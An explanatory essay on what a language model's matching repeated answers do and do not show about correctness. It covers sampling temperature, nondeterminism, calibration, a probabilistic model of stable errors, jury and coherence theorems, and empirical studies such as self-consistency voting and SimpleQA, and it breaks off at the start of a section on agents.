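# What a Language Model's Repeated Answers Tell Its Users

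## What it means for a model to repeat an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The model usually chooses each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, and some users ask again to test an answer. If the same answer comes back, they may conclude that the model is sure of it, that it comes from a good source, or that somebody has checked it. Whether the repetition supports any of these conclusions depends on what caused it.

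Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the physicist Richard Feynman's birth date in five separate conversations, and every reply gives May 11, 1918. The date is right, but the user has only the five matching replies to go on. A model that had learned a wrong date from its training text could also have given five matching replies. So could a model whose probabilities were split between two dates, if its operator had turned the randomness off.

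### From probabilities to an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this pick as a weighted random choice. A complete answer produced this way is a sample, and asking the same question in a new conversation normally produces another sample.

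A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. At temperature 1, the draw uses the probabilities as the model computed them. Lower values shift probability toward the most probable token, while higher values spread it more evenly, so unlikely tokens turn up more often. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

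Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Take a question with two possible answers, where the model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

$$P_T(A) = \frac{0.6^{1/T}}{0.6^{1/T} + 0.4^{1/T}}$$

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, and the share of A becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

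| Setting | Share of samples that give A | Chance that five samples all give A |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% | 8% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 16% |
| T = 0.2 | 88% | 54% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 100% |

The model is equally uncertain in every row, giving A a probability of 0.6. Only the rule for choosing an answer changes. Someone who gets A five times running may have seen a fairly unlikely run of draws at T = 1, or the only answer greedy decoding could produce.

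Chat windows usually do not show the temperature. Developers who use a model through a programming interface can sometimes set it. AWS's *Request and Response*, a documentation page for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, lists temperature as an optional setting between 0 and 1, with a default of 1. Some newer models do not allow this. According to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the setting and ignores any value a developer requests, including zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it either.

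The example treats each answer as a single token. Real answers usually contain many tokens, the temperature affects each one, and the same meaning can begin in several ways. A reply to a yes-or-no question might open with "Yes" at a probability of 0.35, "Correct" at 0.25 and "No" at 0.40. Greedy decoding would then give "No" every time, although the two openings that mean yes have a combined probability of 0.60. An answer can therefore be repeated every time even when it has a lower probability than its opposite.

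### Other causes of sameness

Users who take repetition as a good sign are usually thinking of cases where the model strongly favours one answer. If the model gives answer A with probability 0.99, five samples at temperature 1 will all be A about 95% of the time. This agreement reflects the model's probabilities, and estimating the probability that A is correct requires further assumptions.

A service can also store a reply and send it again when the same question arrives, which programmers call caching. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), on a system that lets ordinary programs hand tasks to a language model, mentions caching and reusing responses as a way to make runs of such programs deterministic. If a user asks a question five times and gets the same cached reply each time, those five replies are only one sample of the model's output. The user usually has no direct way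 to tell that the replies came from a cache.

When a user asks again in the same conversation, the first answer can also cause the repetition, because it is part of the model's input and the new reply depends on it. A user who wants a fresh sample can get one by opening a new conversation.

The wording of the replies can help tell these causes apart. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing model outputs, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered one prompt five times, in 386 words on average. Any two replies overlapped by only 42.4% on average. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run at temperature 0.7 produced a new text. At temperature zero, exact repeats of a prompt gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 9% with llama3.1-8b. Five long replies that match word for word therefore suggest a low temperature or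 a cache. If the replies give the same fact in different words, a strongly favoured answer is a better explanation than either. Wording helps little with a bare date or name, which a model can write in only a few ways.

Both works counted shared words but did not test whether the meaning had changed. The drift experiments show that stability at temperature zero can depend on keeping the prompt the same. When the experimenters altered the prompts, the share of distinct outputs rose to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and 27% for llama3.1-8b.

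### Why temperature zero still varies

In theory, greedy decoding gives identical text every time, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, explains why in detail. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because it cannot keep enough digits to store both the large number and the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1.

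A user's answer can change because of other people's traffic, even when the question, the model and the settings stay the same. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the service is. Thinking Machines found that this is the main cause, not the common explanation that parallel hardware runs many additions at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order. A graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data a thousand times gets the same result every time, down to the last bit.

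To measure the effect, the company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens and gave his birth date as May 11, 1918. The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other 8. When the company used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate timing test, an improved version took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software finished in 26.

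The two leading tokens must have been nearly tied at that point, because rounding can reverse their order only if they are very close. Yet 99% of the replies had the same one, so the split of 992 to 8 does not reflect the model's probabilities for the two phrases. Somebody who drew five replies at that rate would see "Queens" all five times about 96% of the time. The difference doesn't matter here because Queens is part of New York City, but a near tie between a right and a wrong date could look just as settled to the user.

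*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how this numerical noise affects the token probabilities behind the text. Across several models, processors and batch sizes, the effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The 0.6 and 0.4 of the worked example both fall in the sensitive range. At temperatures above zero, such shifts can also change the text, in addition to the variation from the random draw.

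### Consistency, confidence, calibration and accuracy

A model's answers are consistent when several samples for one question share a meaning, as the five Feynman replies do. "May 11, 1918" and "11 May 1918" count as the same answer. Judging sameness is harder for longer replies, which is one reason researchers like multiple-choice tests. In these tests an answer is a single letter, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* notes that it is trivial to check whether two answers match and, separately, whether they are correct.

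Confidence can mean the probability that a model gives its answer, or the certainty that the reply expresses in words. In the worked example, the probability of A is 0.6 at every temperature, while consistency ranges from modest to perfect. At temperature 1, the share of samples that give A estimates that probability, but only roughly with five samples. At lower temperatures the share overstates it, and under greedy decoding every sample gives A, so the share doesn't reveal the probability. A phrase such as "I am certain" expresses confidence in the second sense and may not match the probability.

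Calibration is how closely a confidence signal matches the share of answers that are correct at that level. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6 on each of 1,000 questions. If about 600 of the answers are right, the model is well calibrated at that level; if 300 are right, it is overconfident. Measuring calibration requires many questions with known answers. Drawing a thousand samples for one question would show how the model's probability is divided among answers to that question, but not how well calibrated the model is.

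A model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, can stay the same while the answers change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports a trial in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% in each run. For 33 of the requirements, every run produced the same number of valid test cases, though not necessarily the same ones.

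### Two senses of "reliability"

A measurement is valid if it captures what somebody uses it to find out. A user who counts matching replies to learn whether a date is right is making a measurement, and can ask whether the count is a valid sign of correctness. The word "reliability" makes this question easy to miss because it has two meanings. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and attitudes, call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result. In ordinary speech, a reliable source is one that tends to be right. A ruler that has lost its first centimetre is reliable only in the psychometric sense, since it adds the same centimetre to every length.

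In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability and validity on the same models. They used a Q-sort, an exercise in which people arrange statements from least to most important in columns of fixed size, so that nobody can rate everything highly. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight statements in the top one. Twelve models ranked the same statements, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. The repeatability score was the average correlation between runs, where 1 means identical results. To compare models with people, the researchers used the sorts to calculate how close the statements were to one another, then scored how closely the model's arrangement matched the human one, again with a maximum of 1.

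At temperature zero, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 0.997 for repeatability and 0.065 for likeness to the human arrangement. GPT-5.1 scored much lower for repeatability, at 0.473, but had the highest likeness score of all, at 0.372. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B scored 1.000 for repeatability at both temperatures. Zheng and colleagues treat their likeness scores as undefined, because the method builds a model's arrangement from the differences between its runs, and these models' runs did not differ enough to build one.

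This way of building the arrangement also weakens the contrast between Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1. Ten nearly identical rankings leave only slight differences to work with, so some of Gemini's low score may be noise. A simpler comparison in the same work avoids this problem by correlating each model's average ranking with the closest of three viewpoints that the researchers found among the people. Across all 24 combinations of model and temperature, the correlation never exceeded 0.332, and the median was 0.143. Those 24 include the perfectly repeatable Qwen models, so even their rankings resembled the people's viewpoints weakly at best. A program that always listed the statements by catalogue number would also score 1.000 for repeatability.

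Validity here means similarity to one group, the 35 people the researchers recruited through personal networks. Of these, 31 were under 35, and Zheng and colleagues do not present the group's values as the correct ones. The team also reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1 and found that the average rankings under different wordings correlated at only 0.099 at temperature zero and 0.302 at 0.7. These figures are rough, because the team ran each wording only three times and the model varied a good deal even under a single wording. But they suggest that rephrasing a request can change a model's answers in ways that repeating it word for word would not reveal.

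## What repeated answers can show in theory

How far five matching replies should raise a user's belief in an answer depends mostly on how often the model repeats its mistakes. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a user asks a language model a large number of questions, each with two candidate answers, and draws every sample in a new conversation. The questions fall into three groups:

- Stable-right questions make up a share *a* of the total. The model gives the right answer in every sample.
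- Stable-wrong questions make up a share *b*. The model gives the wrong answer in every sample, which researchers call a self-consistent error.
- Unstable questions make up the remaining share *c*. Each sample has a probability *q* of being right and 1 − *q* of being wrong.

The user knows these shares but can't tell which group a particular question belongs to.

There are two ways to get *n* right answers in a row. Either the question is stable-right, or it is unstable and every draw happened to be right, so the total probability is a + c·qⁿ. By the same reasoning, the probability of *n* identical wrong answers is b + c·(1 − q)ⁿ. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability that an answer is correct once it has come back *n* times:

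$$P(\text{correct} \mid n \text{ identical}) = \frac{a + c\,q^n}{a + b + c\,\bigl(q^n + (1-q)^n\bigr)}$$

As *n* grows, the terms with *q* in them shrink toward zero, and the result approaches a/(a + b).

With the invented values a = 0.60, b = 0.15, c = 0.25 and q = 0.5, a single answer is right with probability 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.725. Two identical answers raise the probability to 0.6625/0.875, or about 0.757, and five raise it to about 0.794. It never passes 0.80, however many times the answer is repeated.

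Repeated sampling helps here only by filtering out unstable questions. These make up a quarter of all questions but only about 2% of those on which five samples agree, so a sixth sample can filter out very few more. Almost all the remaining questions are stable. The model answers four of these correctly for every one it gets wrong, and more samples cannot change that ratio.

### Five samples are not five witnesses

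A reader might treat the five samples as independent witnesses, each right 72.5% of the time. If the two candidate answers look equally likely at the start, the odds on either one are 1 to 1. A witness is 0.725/0.275, or about 2.64, times as likely to report an answer if it is true as if it is false, so each matching report multiplies the odds by 2.64. Five matching reports bring the odds to about 127 to 1, a probability of 0.992.

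| Identical answers | Probability correct, from the formula | Probability correct, if the answers came from independent witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 0.948 |
| 5 | 0.794 | 0.992 |
| 10 | just under 0.800 | 0.9999 |

After five matching answers, this reader expects to be wrong in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The true figure in the example is about 21 in 100.

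The two calculations give the same result for the first answer but differ from the second onward. A second sample matches the first answer 91% of the time if that answer was right and 77% of the time if it was wrong. The second figure is so high because more than half of the model's errors are stable. A match therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 1.18, instead of 2.64. By the fifth sample, the multiplier has dropped to 1.04.

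The same assumption can also mislead a user who looks at many questions at once. In the example, five samples agree on about 77% of the questions. Independent witnesses would agree that often only if each were right about 95% of the time. A user who assumed the samples were independent would conclude that the model is about 95% accurate, when its actual accuracy is 72.5%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

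The best-known theorem about combining judgments, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785, also assumes independence. It concerns majority votes between a right and a wrong option. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares such votes to tosses of a coin biased toward the truth. If voters are right 72.5% of the time, a majority of five is right about 87% of the time. The 0.992 in the table is higher because it applies only to cases where all five agree.

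Real votes are seldom independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that votes can be dependent even when no voter influences another. Jurors who vote in secret and have never talked have still heard the same testimony, so if a witness lied convincingly, many of them will go wrong together. Common causes like this testimony usually make errors cluster. Samples from separate conversations also have a common cause, because the same learned parameters produce all of them, even though no sample affects any other.

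One remedy is to hold the common causes fixed and ask whether the votes are then independent. In the worked example they are, because each sample is a separate draw once the question's group is fixed. This is why the formula can multiply *q* by itself. But holding the causes fixed makes it harder to meet the theorem's other condition, that voters be right more often than not. Jurors who are competent in general may be mostly wrong when a witness lies well, and the model is never right on a stable-wrong question. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a tension between independence and competence, and think that realistic decisions almost never satisfy both conditions.

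They therefore offer a theorem with a weaker condition, under which voters may be incompetent in some circumstances as long as competence is more common. The majorities of larger groups still do better, but the probability of a right verdict approaches a limit below 1. The limit is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. In the worked example this is 0.60 + 0.125, or 0.725, the same as the accuracy of a single sample. Taking the majority of many samples gains nothing because each sample is right only half the time on the unstable questions. If *q* were 0.7, a single sample would be right 77.5% of the time, and the majority of a very large number would approach 85%, since the 15% of questions that are stable-wrong would remain wrong.

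Additional votes would be more informative if each one rested on new evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine doctors who each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient. Even then, something hidden in the patient's physiology might spoil all the tests. A user who asks a model again, without giving it anything new to consult, gets another sample from what the model had already learned, rather than the result of a new test.

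### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have studied a similar problem with witnesses who agree. In 1946 C. I. Lewis described rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report might count for little, but several together could make the story highly probable, because false witnesses have so many stories to choose from that two are unlikely to pick the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles. Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2003, revised 2025), recounts the debate that followed.

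A birth date has thousands of possible wrong values, but this strengthens Lewis's argument less for a model's repeated answers than for independent witnesses. Suppose that on unstable questions half the samples are right, as before, while the wrong ones spread evenly over ten different answers. Two identical answers now raise the probability to 0.809 instead of 0.757. Two independent witnesses whose errors spread over ten answers would raise it to 0.986. The model's figure is lower because its stable errors do not spread. When it has learned one wrong date, it gives that date every time, however many other wrong dates are possible.

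Lewis held that the witnesses must each have at least a little credibility for their agreement to count. Laurence BonJour denied this in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 gave proofs in Lewis's favour. The proofs use a standard definition of independence, under which learning of one report does not change the probability of another once it is settled whether the claim is true. A witness without credibility is equally likely to make the claim whether or not it is true, so any number of independent reports from such witnesses leaves the odds of the claim unchanged.

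Samples from one model do not meet this definition. In the worked example, a sample gives the wrong answer with probability 0.275. Once one sample has given the wrong answer, the next does so with probability 0.773.

Huemer later thought the standard definition was too strict. His replacement requires only that, after the first report, a second matching report is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The samples meet this condition, since the probability of a second match is 0.914 if the claim is true and 0.773 if it is false. The condition guarantees that a second matching answer makes the claim more probable, but the increase can be arbitrarily small, and here it is about three percentage points.

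Philosophers have proposed several numerical measures of coherence, meaning how well a set of claims fits together. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no informative measure can guarantee that a more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. A score computed from the claims alone cannot take account of how reliable the witnesses are, which can affect which set is more probable. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims, one of which is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other if they are more reliable.

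The same restriction matters for repeated answers because these measures use only the probabilities of what the reports claim and ignore where the reports came from. Five samples that give May 11, 1918 would score the same as five archivists who had each found that date in a different register. On a measure that Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999, the score for identical reports also grows without limit as their number rises. Olsson suggests that this measure captures how striking an agreement is, which may be what impresses users.

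Some critics deny that the impossibility results make coherence useless as a sign of truth, and some dispute which factors the proofs hold constant. According to Olsson, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. Coherence would then be a fallible guide, much like repetition in the worked example. But the proofs and the simulations both concern independent reports, so they do not help a user who has only one model to ask.

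### Why a contradiction counts for more

If the second sample contradicts the first, the user knows the question is unstable, because only unstable questions can produce contradictions. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is *q*(1 − *q*), and the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is (1 − *q*)*q*. These are equal, so the first answer is right with probability 0.5, whatever the value of *q*.

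The contradiction therefore lowers belief in the first answer from 0.725 to 0.5, a drop of 0.225. Agreement would have raised it to 0.757, a gain of 0.032. The drop is seven times the gain, and the reason is that agreement is seven times as common. Two samples agree on 87.5% of the questions and disagree on 12.5%. Before drawing the second sample, a user who reasons consistently must expect, on average, to end up at the current level of belief:

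$$0.875 \times 0.757 + 0.125 \times 0.5 \approx 0.725$$

An outcome the user expected can change their belief only a little, and a surprising one must change it more, because their average belief across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, must equal the belief they started with. The more stable a model's answers are, the stronger this effect becomes.

The reader who treats the answers as independent witnesses handles a contradiction correctly. Two equally credible witnesses who disagree cancel each other out, which also leaves the probability at 0.5. This reader is wrong only when the answers agree, and arrives at a probability of 0.874 after two matching answers.

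A similar asymmetry appears in the debate on testimony. Olsson notes that signs of incoherence among beliefs are often a good reason to consider revising them. Someone can accept this without thinking that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. Similarly, a user can treat two conflicting dates as a reason to look the date up without treating two matching dates as confirmation.

### What the result depends on

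The share of stable errors, *b*, matters most in the formula. If it is close to zero, repetition becomes strong evidence. In the table, *q* stays at 0.5 and the three shares vary.

| Stable-right (a) | Stable-wrong (b) | Unstable (c) | One answer | Five identical answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.794 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.795 | 0.965 | 0.984 |
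| 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.725 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

If a model makes no stable errors, five identical answers are right 98% of the time, and a user who trusts repetition is nearly as well off as the reader with five witnesses. Whether a given model comes near this on a given kind of question has to be measured. The bottom row shows the opposite case, where greedy decoding fixes every answer and half of the formerly unstable questions end up with the right one. Repetition then adds no information, just as when answers come from a cache, and the probability of being right stays the same as after the first answer.

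The value of *q* matters too. If it is 0.7, the probability rises from 0.775 for one answer to 0.814 for three, then slowly falls back toward 0.80. It falls because three matching answers on an unstable question are very likely to be right, and longer runs filter out these right answers along with the wrong ones. An answer that wins four samples out of five is right about 93% of the time, compared with 81% for a unanimous five, because the one different answer shows that the question is not stable-wrong. This result depends on the example's assumption that the model favors the right answer on every unstable question. A real model will favor the wrong answer on some of them, and a four-to-one majority on those will usually be wrong.

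The sharp division into groups is also a simplification. If the model gives one wrong answer to a question with probability 0.99, the question is unstable by definition, but five samples will usually all agree on that answer. For a user who asks five times, the question is in practice a stable error. The limit in the formula describes a very large number of samples, and a few samples cannot separate stable questions from nearly stable ones.

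Finally, the shares describe a whole collection of questions, so the user has to decide which collection a new question belongs to. A model may have few stable errors about famous physicists and many about minor local officials. Someone who learned to trust five matching answers about physicists would then trust five matching answers about officials too much.

### Several copies of the morning paper

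Measuring *b*, like measuring calibration, requires questions with known answers. In the worked example, repeating a great many questions would show that 75% of them are stable, but not how many of those the model gets wrong.

Ludwig Wittgenstein makes a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he writes that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". He considers someone who is unsure whether they have remembered a train's departure time correctly and who checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page can confirm the remembered time only if the page could itself be tested for correctness. Otherwise, he says, it is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its contents are true.

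Wittgenstein's passage belongs to an argument about whether there could be a language whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains. His opponent wants to justify the use of a word by looking it up in a table that exists only in the imagination, and Wittgenstein uses the timetable and the newspaper to show why this would not justify it. The newspaper example also applies outside that argument, including to testimony, because it depends only on all the copies coming from the same source.

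The comparison to copies of a newspaper fits some repeated answers better than others. Replies from a cache are exact copies, and replies under greedy decoding come close. Samples at a higher temperature are less like copies. If one copy of a newspaper has a smudged digit in a telephone number, another copy will show which digit was printed, but not whether the reporter wrote the number down correctly. Similarly, drawing new samples can expose an answer that came from an unlucky draw, but it does nothing about errors the model has learned.

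### What asking again can catch

Trusting repeated claims can be reasonable, since in ordinary life they often reach people from separate sources. Even with a single source, the user in the worked example benefits from repeating the questions. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions once each, getting 725 right and 275 wrong. The user then draws four more samples per question and sets aside every question on which the five answers differ.

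About 766 questions pass. The model is right on about 608 of these and wrong on about 158, so the error rate has fallen from 27.5% to 20.6%. On the 234 questions the user set aside, half of the first answers were wrong. Someone who can look up only some of the answers would do better to start with these, because they are more than twice as likely to be wrong as the answers that passed. The procedure has found 117 of the 275 original errors without any outside information.

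Repetition also cast doubt on 117 correct first answers and missed all 150 stable errors. The user benefits if they treat each answer that passed as having a probability of about 0.79 of being correct, but is worse off if they stop checking those answers, because most of the remaining errors are among the answers that look most settled.

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repetitions. Unstable questions account for 125 of the wrong first answers. A second sample contradicts about 62 of these, and a third brings the total to about 94. By the fifth sample the total is 117, so further samples could reveal only about eight more.

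## How often agreement between samples goes with correctness

To test how often repeated answers are right, researchers ask models many questions with known answers and draw several samples for each. In most of these tests, answers shared by more samples are right more often. The difference varies widely between models and subjects, and some weak models did worse on the questions they answered consistently than on the others.

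### Voting over many samples

Early evidence came from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), a paper on improving models' answers to reasoning problems. The researchers had models write out their reasoning before answering, drew 40 samples for each problem, and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

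In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding subtracted only the 20 miles and gave 40. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues expected this pattern because different correct lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. Lewis's argument about witnesses has the same form, and it applies here to the extent that the model's wrong answers differ from one another.

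Voting helped less on other material. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Even on GSM8K, the most common of the 40 answers was wrong for about a quarter of the problems.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The model's probabilities for whole solutions were less useful. Weighting each vote by its solution's length-adjusted probability left accuracy at 74.1%, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

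### Semantic entropy

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers, but when they are sentences, someone first has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy for this case, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect false statements by models. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic idea as grouping the samples by meaning, then calculating the entropy of the groups, which is a measure of spread.

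A simple version works as follows. Suppose a user asks where a local official was born and draws ten samples.

1. Group the replies by meaning. "Leeds" and "She was born in Leeds" go together. Six replies mean Leeds, three mean York and one means Hull.
2. Divide each count by ten, which gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.
3. Multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign:

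$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

If all ten replies meant Leeds, the entropy would be 0. A split of nine to one would give 0.33, and ten different towns would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded replies that all meant Leeds would also score 2.30. The entropy doesn't depend on which town is right, so ten replies that all wrongly gave York would score 0 as well.

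### Measuring how well a score separates right from wrong

Many researchers judge a score such as entropy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three right answers have the support of 10, 9 and 6 samples out of ten, and two wrong answers have the support of 9 and 4. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has more support in four, less in one and the same in one, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

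In the previous section's worked example, all five samples agreed for 84% of the right first answers and 57% of the wrong ones. Unanimity, used as a score, therefore has an AUROC of about 0.63, and it raised the probability that the first answer was correct from 0.725 to 0.794.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A value of 0.8 means that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time, not that 80% of the answers with high scores are right. These pairs usually combine answers to different questions, so a score can have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones.

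### Asking each question 100 times

Calibration is more directly useful to a user who has counted matching answers, because it shows whether 60 matching answers in 100 mean a 60% chance of being right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They used SimpleQA, their set of 4,326 short questions that each have one indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct.

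OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) compares four models without web browsing: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. For all four, the more often a model gave an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. o1-preview was the best calibrated, with the frequency of its answers roughly equal to their accuracy. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini. Despite its good calibration, o1-preview answered only 42.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly.

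Two features of the test could have affected these results. Wei and colleagues matched answers by their exact text, so the same date in two formats counted as two answers. This lowers an answer's measured frequency and can make an overconfident model look better calibrated. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from earlier OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Questions that those models always got wrong were therefore more likely to be kept than questions they got wrong only sometimes, so SimpleQA may contain more of the GPT-4 family's repeated errors than an ordinary set of questions would.

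Training can also make a model give an answer more often than that answer is likely to be correct. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which can concentrate probability on a single answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that models trained this way were poorly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. By the temperature formula given earlier, a split of 90% to 10% at temperature 1 becomes about 71% to 29% at 2.5.

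*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reports an engineer's small exploratory test of four newer models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. The engineer asked each model, with web search on, for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered every question five times in separate conversations, and the engineer then repeated the whole run. The less the five answers varied, the closer they were on average to the true number, and a straight line accounted for 94% of the variation in this closeness.

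Part of this close fit comes from how the engineer defined the two quantities. If the true figure is 100 hours and a model answers 100 four times and 70 once, the one wrong answer lowers both the average accuracy (to 94%) and the stability score (to about 87%). The five results farthest from the line are more informative. All five concerned the two leagues with the least web coverage, and in four of them the answers were more consistent than accurate. In some of these cases, the model had guessed too many games per season every time.

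The engineer also found that the answers were artificially consistent at first because the chat services' memory feature, which carries information from one conversation to another, was on. A user who wants fresh samples from such a service therefore has to turn memory off as well as open a new conversation.

### The consistency hypothesis

Methods that use agreement to estimate confidence assume that right answers tend to resemble a model's other answers more than wrong ones do. Xiao and colleagues call this the consistency hypothesis and tested three versions of it:

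- *Sim-Correct*: a right answer is more similar to the other right answers to the same question than a wrong answer is.
- *Sim-Separate*: right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
- *Sim-Any*: a right answer is more similar to all the other answers than a wrong answer is.

Sim-Any is the only version a user can act on, because the other two require knowing which answers are right. To test it, the researchers compared each sample with every other sample for the same question, then checked whether right answers had a higher mean similarity score than wrong ones. For most experiments, they measured similarity by dividing the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

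They used eight datasets, covering question answering, summarization and translating requests into SQL, a language for searching databases. For each item they drew 30 samples, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. All three versions held on average in every dataset.

Xiao and colleagues then used each sample's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. Depending on the kind of average, its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85 on two sets of general questions and between 0.74 and 0.76 on one set of SQL tasks. Scores based on average token probability had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.75 on the general questions and 0.62 on the SQL tasks, so comparing samples worked better than using the model's probabilities for one answer.

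Mixing temperatures probably raised these AUROC figures. A sample at temperature 1.5 is more likely than one at 0.25 both to differ from the rest and to be wrong, which strengthens the association between agreement and correctness. When the researchers drew all the samples for a question-answering test at 0.25, the difference between right and wrong answers was smaller. Someone who asks a chatbot repeatedly will usually get every answer at the same temperature, so the figures may be too high for them.

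On two of the three SQL datasets, the link between agreement and correctness was weaker for a model with extra training on such tasks than for one given only a few examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra training may make wrong answers less varied. The two models also came from different developers, so the difference may not be due to the training.

### Agents and the problem of difficulty

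Agreement can go with correctness simply because easy questions produce both. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, examined this using agents, models that work through a task in steps and use tools. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several texts. Each agent could search for a document, open it, or submit an answer.

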